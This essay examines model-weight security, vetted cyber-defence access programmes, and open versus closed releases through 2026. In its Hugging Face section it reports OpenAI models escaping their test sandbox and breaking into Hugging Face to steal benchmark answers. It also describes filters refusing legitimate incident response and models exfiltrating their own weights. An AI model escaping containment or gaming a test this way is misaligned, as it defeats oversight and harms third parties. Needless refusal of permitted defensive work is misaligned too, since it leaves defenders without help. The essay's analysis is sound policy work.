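In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The company described filters against weapons-related requests and measures to protect model weights from non-state attackers. The weight protections included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' computers, and two-person approval for sensitive actions.

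Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 keeps the ASL-3 protections for all the company's models and requires security against insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including chief executives, and refers to RAND's SL4. In effect, Anthropic is still obliged to defend against criminals, but defence against states is now something it hopes all developers will adopt together. RAND's judgement that no company could reach the top level alone gave Anthropic a reason for the change, but the recommendation does not bind any developer, including Anthropic.

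OpenAI's framework requires extra security during development once a model reaches, or is likely to reach, the Critical level. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". According to Reuters, OpenAI could not rule out in August that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, so it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its strengthened controls.

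The pause shows that a laboratory will sometimes delay its most valuable project for the sake of security. But OpenAI tightened its controls only after an embarrassing failure, and outsiders can't tell from the pause alone what level of attacker the new controls would stop. The July incident also showed that an intruder does not have to be human. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the laboratory as an insider threat, and many defences against spies would also work against such a model.

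### The value of a stolen model

Sceptics of heavy security argue that current models do not justify it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several reasons why a thief might gain little, though Banerjee does not oppose security. A state that sold access to a stolen model would probably lose money, because it would have fewer chips and higher costs than the original developer. The weights reveal the model's design but not much about how to train the next one. And if open models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer can wait and get something similar for free.

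The last point is weaker for hacking, where AISI put the gap at four to seven months. A criminal with a stolen model would have that long to use abilities that few defenders have prepared for. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls SL3 appropriate for current models because criminals might steal and publish the weights. The harm to society could then be far greater than the thief's profit.

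Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research, because a rival country could use a stolen copy to catch up. Outsiders also know least about unreleased models, so it is hard to argue from the public models of a given month that a laboratory has nothing worth protecting.

The sceptics also assume that security can wait until a model needs it. Nevo estimates that American companies would need years to become able to withstand hostile states, because they would first have to develop new chips, buildings and ways of vetting staff. He recommends building these now and deciding later when to use them. Somebody would still have to pay for the preparation, so this only partly answers the objection about cost, but laboratories wouldn't have to work under the strictest conditions when their models don't need them.

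### Unix, cryptography and copied films

Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, argues that protecting weights will become less important as models improve. He says he has watched three similar attempts at control fail. The first, which he considers the most comparable, concerned the source code of the Unix operating system. From about 1975, AT&T gave the code to universities under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored the terms and shared copies privately. By about 1995, Linux, which anyone could read and change, had become a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out. The other two were governments' attempts to stop the spread of cryptography and the music and film industries' attempts to stop copying.

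Muffett considers RAND's advice sound for something like a company's staff database but useless for frontier models. He thinks that companies win by giving their work away and improving it faster than their rivals, and that companies that rely on politicians and lawyers to protect their lead will lose it.

These examples differ from a closed model's weights in how the secret got out. AT&T gave its Unix code to universities because researchers had to read it, and a film company has to send people a film before they can watch it, but customers can use a closed model without receiving any of its weights. Meta's LLaMA is a much better match for Unix, since Meta sent the weights to approved researchers and the weights leaked within days. Cryptography differs in another way, because it consists of methods that a programmer can reimplement from a published description, whereas someone who has read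 about a frontier model still has to pay to train one.

Muffett's comparison is stronger on substitutes. Linux was a new system written by other people, and it would have displaced Unix even if AT&T had never lost a line of code. Open-weight developers are doing the same to closed models. No amount of security prevents that, nor does it stop large-scale distillation. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on that scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Secrecy may well be pointless for a company that wants to dominate a market for decades, but a developer that wants to give others six months to repair their software needs much less from it.

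Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat in 2023 that security usually comes from openness, applying a common argument for open-source software to model weights. This is a good reason to publish the design of a security system, but cryptographers who do so still keep their keys secret. A developer could likewise explain in detail how it guards its weights without releasing them.

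### State attackers

The most pessimistic sceptics think no company can keep a determined state out. Brundage sets out their case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* before disagreeing with it. The attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many routes. AI companies depend on many software and hardware suppliers, and some employees may be spies or under pressure from spies. Governments have failed to protect even more sensitive things. Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for American security clearances. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, despite serious efforts to secure it, with the Stuxnet attack, which reportedly cost about $1 billion.

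Brundage accepts most of this, and he expects companies to fail if they try to protect everything. Ideas about how to train models are especially hard to keep secret, because an employee can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also notes that such ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Brundage therefore wants companies to concentrate on the weights, because they are enormous and sit in a few data centres, and almost no one needs to handle them directly.

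He proposes that nobody be able to move weights out of a data centre without the approval of several people. Hardware at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of data, guards would watch anyone who came near the chips, and well-funded teams would repeatedly try to break in. The goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than training an equivalent one.

Brundage argues from other fields that this can work. He largely credits good security for the fact that no terrorist has ever obtained a nuclear weapon and used it on New York. He also points to the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, which protect secret keys worth billions of dollars while much of the world relies on those keys every day. Both comparisons are loose, because nuclear weapons spend almost all their time in storage and a secret key is tiny and can stay in one well-guarded device,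 whereas thousands of chips constantly use a frontier model's weights. RAND adds that a state's costs per theft may be low, because it can reuse tools it has already paid for. Brundage's design is plausible, but no one has yet tested it against a state.

Security that fails against states can still be worth having. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a model it has stolen, since that would reveal the theft and cause a diplomatic crisis. Criminals and activists have less to lose by publishing. A laboratory that keeps them out might still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. That would be a serious loss for national security, but the weights probably wouldn't become available to every fraudster and amateur biologist.

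### What security costs in research speed

Lost time is a bigger burden for a laboratory than equipment and guards. Researchers who cannot see each other's work solve problems more slowly, and people who dislike the security rules can join a competitor. Rules that work for governments may not work at a laboratory at all. Many important researchers at American companies are foreign citizens, so a company that required security clearances could lose the people who gave it its lead.

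Brundage thinks a security measure that halves the speed of research is untenable for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind, because a year's work would take two years. If research slowed by 10%, the same work would take about 13 months, which a company with a three-month lead could survive. Nevo notes that each company would be safer if all of them tightened security, but a company that does so alone falls behind, and it bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals its model.

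The strictest measures could also change how developers train models. The draft SL5 standard requires the machines that hold the weights to all be in one building, with no direct network connection to similar machines elsewhere. Large transfers would have to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, and list the problem as unsolved.

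There are two main proposals for reducing the cost. Governments could pay for shared research and facilities, although Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. A laboratory could also apply the strictest rules to only a few models. Attack Surface AI proposes starting with models that only employees use, such as versions without safeguards, because they are often the most dangerous and restricting them doesn't inconvenience customers.

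Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Researchers would then avoid the inconvenience of SL5 until it was necessary. But a laboratory that waited for a test to reveal a dangerous ability would hold the model under weaker protection for up to six months. To avoid that gap, it would have to decide to switch based on forecasts.

### Developers that plan to publish

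RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model once it is public. Before that, the case for security depends on how soon the developer will publish the model and how certain that is. If a model has passed its tests and will be on Hugging Face in two weeks, a thief gains only two weeks of early access, and SL4 would waste money. A theft does more damage if testing is unfinished or if the thief also gets versions that the developer never plans to release. For example, the altered copies of gpt-oss that OpenAI made for its own tests would have saved a thief the cost and effort of retraining the model.

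Intruders could also tamper with weights, which may be worse than theft for an open model. An intruder who alters the weights before publication could plant a hidden weakness in every copy that people download, so protecting the weights is useful until release, even if the model is completely harmless. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights among the elements shared by the policies of twelve companies, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights.

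## The costs of restriction for defenders and the concentration of control

Guarding a dangerous model's weights keeps them from thieves, but it does not help people outside the laboratory who could have used the model to protect themselves. Some advocates of open weights accept that models can be dangerous but argue that restricting them is worse. They most often cite an attack in July 2026, when the victim could not get the help it needed from leading closed models and turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

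### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters its customers face to measure their full ability. The models ran in an isolated environment and could reach the outside only through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access.

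The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark. They used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's processing machines run their code, then collected credentials, spread to several groups of servers, and took test solutions from the company's production database. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents kept trying new routes until one worked, but they were not trying to break anything. A Hugging Face employee noticed that they had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

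Hugging Face's own AI monitoring flagged the intrusion. Its investigators then wanted a model to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had touched. They first tried closed models, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

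A filter that reads only the request cannot solve this problem. If 990 investigators and 10 criminals submit the same piece of malicious code with the same question, the filter must help all 1,000 or refuse them all. Other defenders have met the same obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across frontier models, and The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar recent experience on the writer's own team.

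### A closed attacker and an open defender

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". OpenAI concluded instead that developers need stronger containment and that defenders should apply for its vetted access.

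When Sacks and Delangue made these remarks, nobody at Hugging Face knew which model had attacked the company. OpenAI announced a day after Forlini's article that the attackers were its own closed models. Keeping the weights secret had not protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran the models without safeguards and lost control of them. Publishing the weights would not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI could at least deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, which nobody could have done with a model on thousands of private computers.

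The incident is better evidence about defence, because it shows that filters can obstruct an urgent, legitimate investigation. It does not show that defenders need open models as strong as the attacker's. Hugging Face needed a competent model under its own control, and GLM-5.2 could read the logs well enough despite being months behind the closed frontier in AISI's hacking tests. That is a good reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra.

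Hugging Face was more careful than some of its supporters. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an attack. A small firm without the hardware would have to rent it, and would lose some of the privacy that Hugging Face valued.

### Anthropic's Mythos programme

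Closed developers respond by vetting the person as well as the request. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before others had a comparable model. *Anthropic's latest AI model could let hackers carry out attacks faster* (Lyngaas, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first members, along with the Linux Foundation and security companies such as CrowdStrike.

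The programme began with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, most of them suppliers of critical infrastructure. Other organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Also in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for the general public. It passed risky security questions to the weaker Opus 4.8.

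Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way to widen access. A security product runs Mythos 5 and gives the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot instruct the model to write an attack. This suits a hospital that wants its software checked, but it would not suit investigators who need to ask their own questions about a new kind of intrusion.

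In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for other security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions for the three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
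| Red Team Access | Also authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Also test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the filters stopped all 50 attempts by an ordinary user at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports about the same success rate, 67.6%, with no safeguards.

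The filters therefore distinguish between the tiers, though the tier open to individuals still allows some offensive use, with four attacks in 50 completed. The exercise did not measure how often the filters block defensive work, which was the problem Hugging Face had. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block work their tier permits.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the people left out

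OpenAI admitted more people through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it announced before Glasswing and has since expanded to thousands of individuals and organisations, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of its wider Daybreak programme in August, together with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use the main models for common security work, while Daybreak Red gives them specialised hacking models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI later counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations.

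OpenAI also pays for some of this use, offering defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page. After attacks on American water systems, the company offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. State and utility staff used the models to review code and settings and to write patches while the water kept running.

Two thousand organisations is a lot to vet but a tiny share of those that hackers can attack. Anthropic's rules make access harder for some defenders than for others. Independent researchers can apply for access to analyse malware but not for the tier that covers authorised test attacks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Security companies cannot yet sell products that let customers prompt the model themselves.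 Most members must let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review involving the American government.

Vetting can also delay help during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about four. A company that applied when it discovered an intruder could lose much of the time when the model would be most useful. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own programme only after the attack. Vetted access works best for organisations that have already prepared for an attack, which are not usually the ones that need the most help.

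### Finding, repairing and installing

Supporters of wide access argue that even a dangerous model helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to find and remove software flaws. This requires someone to find and repair each flaw, and users to install the repair. So far, AI has helped most with finding flaws.

Anthropic's first partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic itself also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. In its figures for May 22, the numbers fall quickly after the first step.

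| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The reported flaws include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them. The share is low partly because Anthropic was still early in the 90 days that the industry usually allows for repairs, and it may have missed some patches. But several maintainers told the company that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

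Repair rates were still low in the autumn. By then Anthropic and its partners had found about 135,000 flaws, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, or about 7%. The comparison is rough because one patch can fix several flaws, and most of the data came from only 33 survey reports, in which findings were not all sorted the same way.

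The well-known security specialist Bruce Schneier distrusts the whole account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic will not release the details. Outsiders can check a published patch, but they must rely on Anthropic's word for most of the flaws. The low repair rate is easier to believe than the high discovery rate because it does not make Anthropic look good.

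Installation depends even less on AI. Details of a flaw are usually withheld for about 45 days after a patch appears so that people have time to install it, but some organisations never do. An expert told CyberScoop that AI would speed up attacks but would not change defenders' main difficulty, which is that most cannot see the routes an intruder could take from the first break-in to their critical systems.

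The share of flaws that users are safe from is roughly the product of the three steps:

share closed = share found × share repaired × share installed

In an invented example, defenders find 60% of the flaws, repair half of those and get 60% of users to install the repairs. They close 18% of the flaws, and an attacker needs only one of the rest. A better model that finds 90% of the flaws raises the total to 27%, while repairing 90% of the flaws already being found raises it to about 32%. More access to models is therefore less valuable where maintainers already have a long list of unrepaired flaws, unless the models also do much of the repair work.

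There is some evidence that companies can patch flaws quickly with AI. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in the first three weeks of Anthropic's security product, much faster than the open-source projects did. The companies had paid staff repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects often rely on volunteers. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, but the credits pay for computing time, which cannot replace a maintainer who knows the program.

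Wide access helps defenders most with new software. A programmer who checks code before releasing it can remove a flaw that attackers have not been able to use. With software already on millions of machines, attackers and defenders start at the same time, and attackers have fewer steps to complete. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it predicts that software will eventually be much safer but that the period before then will be risky.

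### Amodei's objection and the reply

Amodei relied on the example of biology when he objected that broad access may not favour defenders. For software, the dispute is mainly about the head start software companies get from receiving a new model before criminals have anything comparable.

Open developers reply that attackers are not waiting. Delangue told Fortune that attackers already use AI agents without guardrails, and that open source is the quickest way to give everyone the same abilities, "not just the biggest companies". This is a fair objection to a programme that began with Apple and Microsoft. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, but perhaps nobody in the programme is checking the hospital's own software.

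The reply is strongest for abilities that attackers already have. Withholding those from defenders achieves nothing, and a filter that blocks ordinary incident response mostly burdens honest people. The reply is weaker for a new ability that only one or two closed models possess, because publication would then give attackers something they lack. Delangue also assumes that defenders will use a published model about as quickly as attackers do, but many probably will not, given the number of flaws that remain unrepaired.

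Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes a reply from Mazin Gilbert, an executive director at the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, who said that all models have vulnerabilities and that people can repair the ones they can see. This is a good argument in the case of companies that build their own systems on open models, but it does not address criminals who download a model to attack someone else.

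### Zuckerberg's essay on concentrated power

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published the essay "The Future Is for Everyone". He imagined a personal superintelligence for each person that would know their goals, manage their tasks, teach them new skills and help them run a business. He presented concentrated control as the greatest danger of AI. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes his objection to the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power".

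The argument against restriction can apply even if AI is dangerous. If a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, whoever controls it has power over everyone else. Restriction leaves that control with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. Even if the people in charge are trustworthy today, others will replace them. On this view, spreading the technology is safer because it prevents any single group from dominating the rest.

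Through their access programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which security firms can use the best tools, which is why Axios called them "kingmakers". Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules, and the export controls of June showed that the American government can cut off access too. Even if both companies act honestly, a security firm that depends on one supplier's approval will hesitate to criticise that supplier.

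The main objection is that equal access also arms people who want to do harm. A balance of power restrains those with something to lose, such as companies and most governments. It does much less to restrain a terrorist who expects to die or a criminal nobody can identify. If one user in a million would attempt a mass attack, 100 million users would include about 100 such people, while a few hundred vetted organisations would probably include none. But if those organisations had exclusive access to a very powerful system, they could together do more harm than any one of the 100 attackers.

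Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that large institutions can hold small attackers in check with more computing power. This helps with hacking, where a defender can run more copies of a model than the attacker, but it helps less against a pathogen, because extra computing power cannot make people immune. The argument also weakens his case about the concentration of control. If safety depends on large institutions having far more computing power, then publishing the weights does not make everyone equal, since Meta can run a million copies of a model that an ordinary person can barely run once.

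Open weights still make companies less dependent on a few expensive suppliers. The German software company SAP has replaced some models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones, and the European bank Revolut reported a 90% fall in coding costs after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. But these models are already public, so a rule that kept only the most dangerous new models closed would preserve the savings, at least until the public models became outdated.

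A government could also limit concentrated power without open weights by requiring several closed developers to compete, letting rejected applicants appeal to an independent body, or having outsiders audit who gets access and why. These measures depend on institutions that could fail or come under a company's influence, whereas a downloaded model would keep working regardless. Whether someone prefers such measures to open weights depends partly on whether they expect more harm from unaccountable institutions or from unknown individuals.

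### Money and regulatory capture

Nearly everyone in this dispute earns more if their side wins. Vetted programmes let Anthropic and OpenAI charge for abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to the public. Axios described this as the best of both worlds for two companies considering selling shares.

Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, so it does not need either side to lose, but free models make it less dependent on a few very large buyers. Hugging Face has built its business on open models, so Delangue has an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion he drew from the July attack.

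Meta earns its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising". By giving models away, Meta also limits what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. An assistant that knows a person's goals would be very useful to an advertising company. A reader worried about concentrated power might ask who will run these assistants and where their data will go. Publishing the weights settles those questions only for people who run the model themselves.

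Sacks's warning that large companies could shape the rules for open models in their own favor is reasonable, because a test that costs $5 million is a minor expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. Amodei's proposed exemption for less capable models would protect most small developers, but not a well-funded open developer whose model is strong enough to need testing. Such a company is a much more serious competitor to Anthropic than a university.

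One can check a proposed rule for regulatory capture without guessing at anyone's intentions, by looking at the cost of compliance, the level of ability at which the rule begins, who runs the tests, and whether an open developer has any realistic way to pass. A rule can fail this check even if its author is sincere, and it can pass even if its author hopes to profit, just as a company that makes smoke alarms may be right that houses need them.

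A company's motives matter more when people have to take its word. Anthropic's count of software flaws deserves some suspicion because outsiders cannot reproduce it, and so does Zuckerberg's description of an assistant that does not yet exist. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more trust. Hugging Face said its experience was no argument against safeguards on closed models, even though it benefits when people turn to open ones. Despite its interest in people trusting closed models, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack.

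## How companies and governments now decide which weights are released

By late 2026 the American companies with the strongest models all kept those models closed. OpenAI, Google and Meta published the weights of weaker models, while Anthropic published none. The American government had also begun to influence releases, but its testing programme covers only closed models, which their developers can correct or withdraw after release.

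### Who publishes what

| Developer | Leading closed model | Leading open-weight model and its licence | Stated reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025), Apache 2.0 | Its tests found that gpt-oss added little risk |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Gemma series (since 2024), now Apache 2.0 | Signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights |
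| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | None | Amodei thinks open weights can carry more risk of misuse |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full (October 2026) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026), Muse Model License | Keeps its most advanced models closed for "security and performance" |
| Moonshot | Sells access to its open model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (late 2026) | Asked large hosting firms for a share of revenue from Kimi K3 |
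| Z.ai | Sells access to its open model | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Held the weights back for two weeks of security testing |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all keep their best models closed, but this shared practice is not a norm. People follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone doesn't. These companies have a simpler reason, which is that they can charge for access. OpenAI's and Meta's safety frameworks also base release on what a model can do, not on whether it is the company's best, so either company could publish its strongest model without breaking its own rules.

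A better test would be a company that stood to gain from publishing its best model but withheld it because other companies withheld theirs. No American developer has clearly been in that position. Nvidia and Reflection publish strong models, but neither has a frontier model to withhold. Withholding the best models is therefore best described as a habit that suits the companies that do it, and it could end when it no longer suits one of them.

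Developers elsewhere have not adopted it consistently. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish models they also sell access to, but Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Mistral announced its Large 4 model in October before publishing the weights, as Lambert noted on October 17.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its practice more than any other large developer. It published its Llama models until the fourth generation fell well behind its rivals' models. In spring 2026, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that the company would keep its next models closed at first, to manage safety risks and "protect specifications", but still intended to publish versions of them. Meta then released Muse Spark as a closed model in April.

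On August 10 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. In early September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish that model's weights.

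Meta released the promised weights on October 15, more than nine weeks after the announcement, under the name Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks the model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on a general index by only about one point. The file name of the title picture in Meta's announcement also contains "1.2". If he is right, Meta had already released two stronger models before this one.

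The second of these was Muse Wonder, which Meta had introduced three days earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that the larger version, Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Businesses can use the smaller version through Meta's API at the same price as Opus 5.5. Wonder Full has no public API, and only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, can use it.

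Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes training the models to refuse harmful requests while still helping security teams find flaws in their own code, but it does not explain why the weights stay private. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Wang also expects open models to dominate the field and wants that development centred in the United States.

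According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta said in August that it would give its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for releases. This is less power than a vote on each model, but it would make it harder for managers to loosen a threshold because a particular model had failed it. However, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors can disagree with him only as long as he tolerates it.

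### Separating safety from commerce

A company's choice to keep weights private while selling access is weak evidence that it is worried about safety, because both caution and profit would lead to the same choice. Decisions that cost the company money are better evidence. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from ordinary customers in April, it gave up sales, although the publicity was worth something. Meta put Muse Wonder on sale the day it announced the model, so the closed weights alone don't show that Meta considered it dangerous.

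In April Meta kept the original Muse Spark closed, partly for safety, but in October it published the weights of an improved successor, Muse Spark Open. If the April model was too dangerous to publish, something must have changed in those six months. One possibility is the successor's extra safety training, though such training is fairly easy to remove. Another is the arrival of strong Chinese models, which would have lowered the marginal risk of publishing a similar one. Danger may also never have been Meta's main reason for keeping the April model closed. Published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

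The commercial reasons for publishing Muse Spark Open are clearer. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports Meta's claim that the model rivals leading Chinese ones and sometimes beats them. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* treats the release as an attempt to regain lost ground, and notes that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher than it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. Meta gave up little revenue by publishing the model, because customers could already get a better one for free.

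OpenAI's hostile testing of gpt-oss is good evidence that safety affected that release. But Altman called for a new open-source strategy after DeepSeek's success, and gpt-oss did not compete with OpenAI's best products. Competition may have made OpenAI want to release an open model, with safety tests then deciding whether gpt-oss could go out.

### What the licences restrict

The Muse Model License shows which kinds of use Meta wants to control. Lambert lists its main conditions:

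- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company with revenue above $20 million a month, counted across its whole business, needs a separate agreement. Financial Express had given the limit as $20 million a year.
- Users must follow a list of permitted and forbidden uses.
- The same terms apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it.

Companies may use Muse Spark Open freely for internal research and applications. Financial Express reported that the licence also lets people train smaller models from it, but Lambert considers it unclear whether they can safely do so, since the condition on outputs might extend Meta's terms to the new model. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation in August, when, eWeek reports, he wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

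These conditions help Meta's business much more than they improve safety. A large hosting firm has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it will probably negotiate, but someone planning a cyberattack will ignore the list of forbidden uses. Lambert expects many ordinary users to ignore parts of the licence too, and expects Meta to pursue only flagrant cases. He also considers such licences an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back, because a competitor's model may come with simpler terms.

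Meta's choice of the Apache licence for Muse Glimmer fits the same pattern. Meta gave up nearly all legal control over a small model and kept more control over one that hosting firms might profitably resell.

### The June order and the suspension of Fable 5

Until June 2026 the American government left these decisions almost entirely to companies. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, prompted largely by the hacking abilities of Mythos. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine certain models during the 30 days before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws.

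The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, a journal on law and national security, Trump could lawfully have created such a system only by using an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one, and he did neither in the order.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, telling Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that this included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of how the administration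 would regulate AI.

It is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer abroad receives text, not the weights, although the text could include working attack code. But a company facing a government order has to decide immediately whether to obey, and a court ruling may take months. Anthropic restored the models only after the controls ended, nearly three weeks later.

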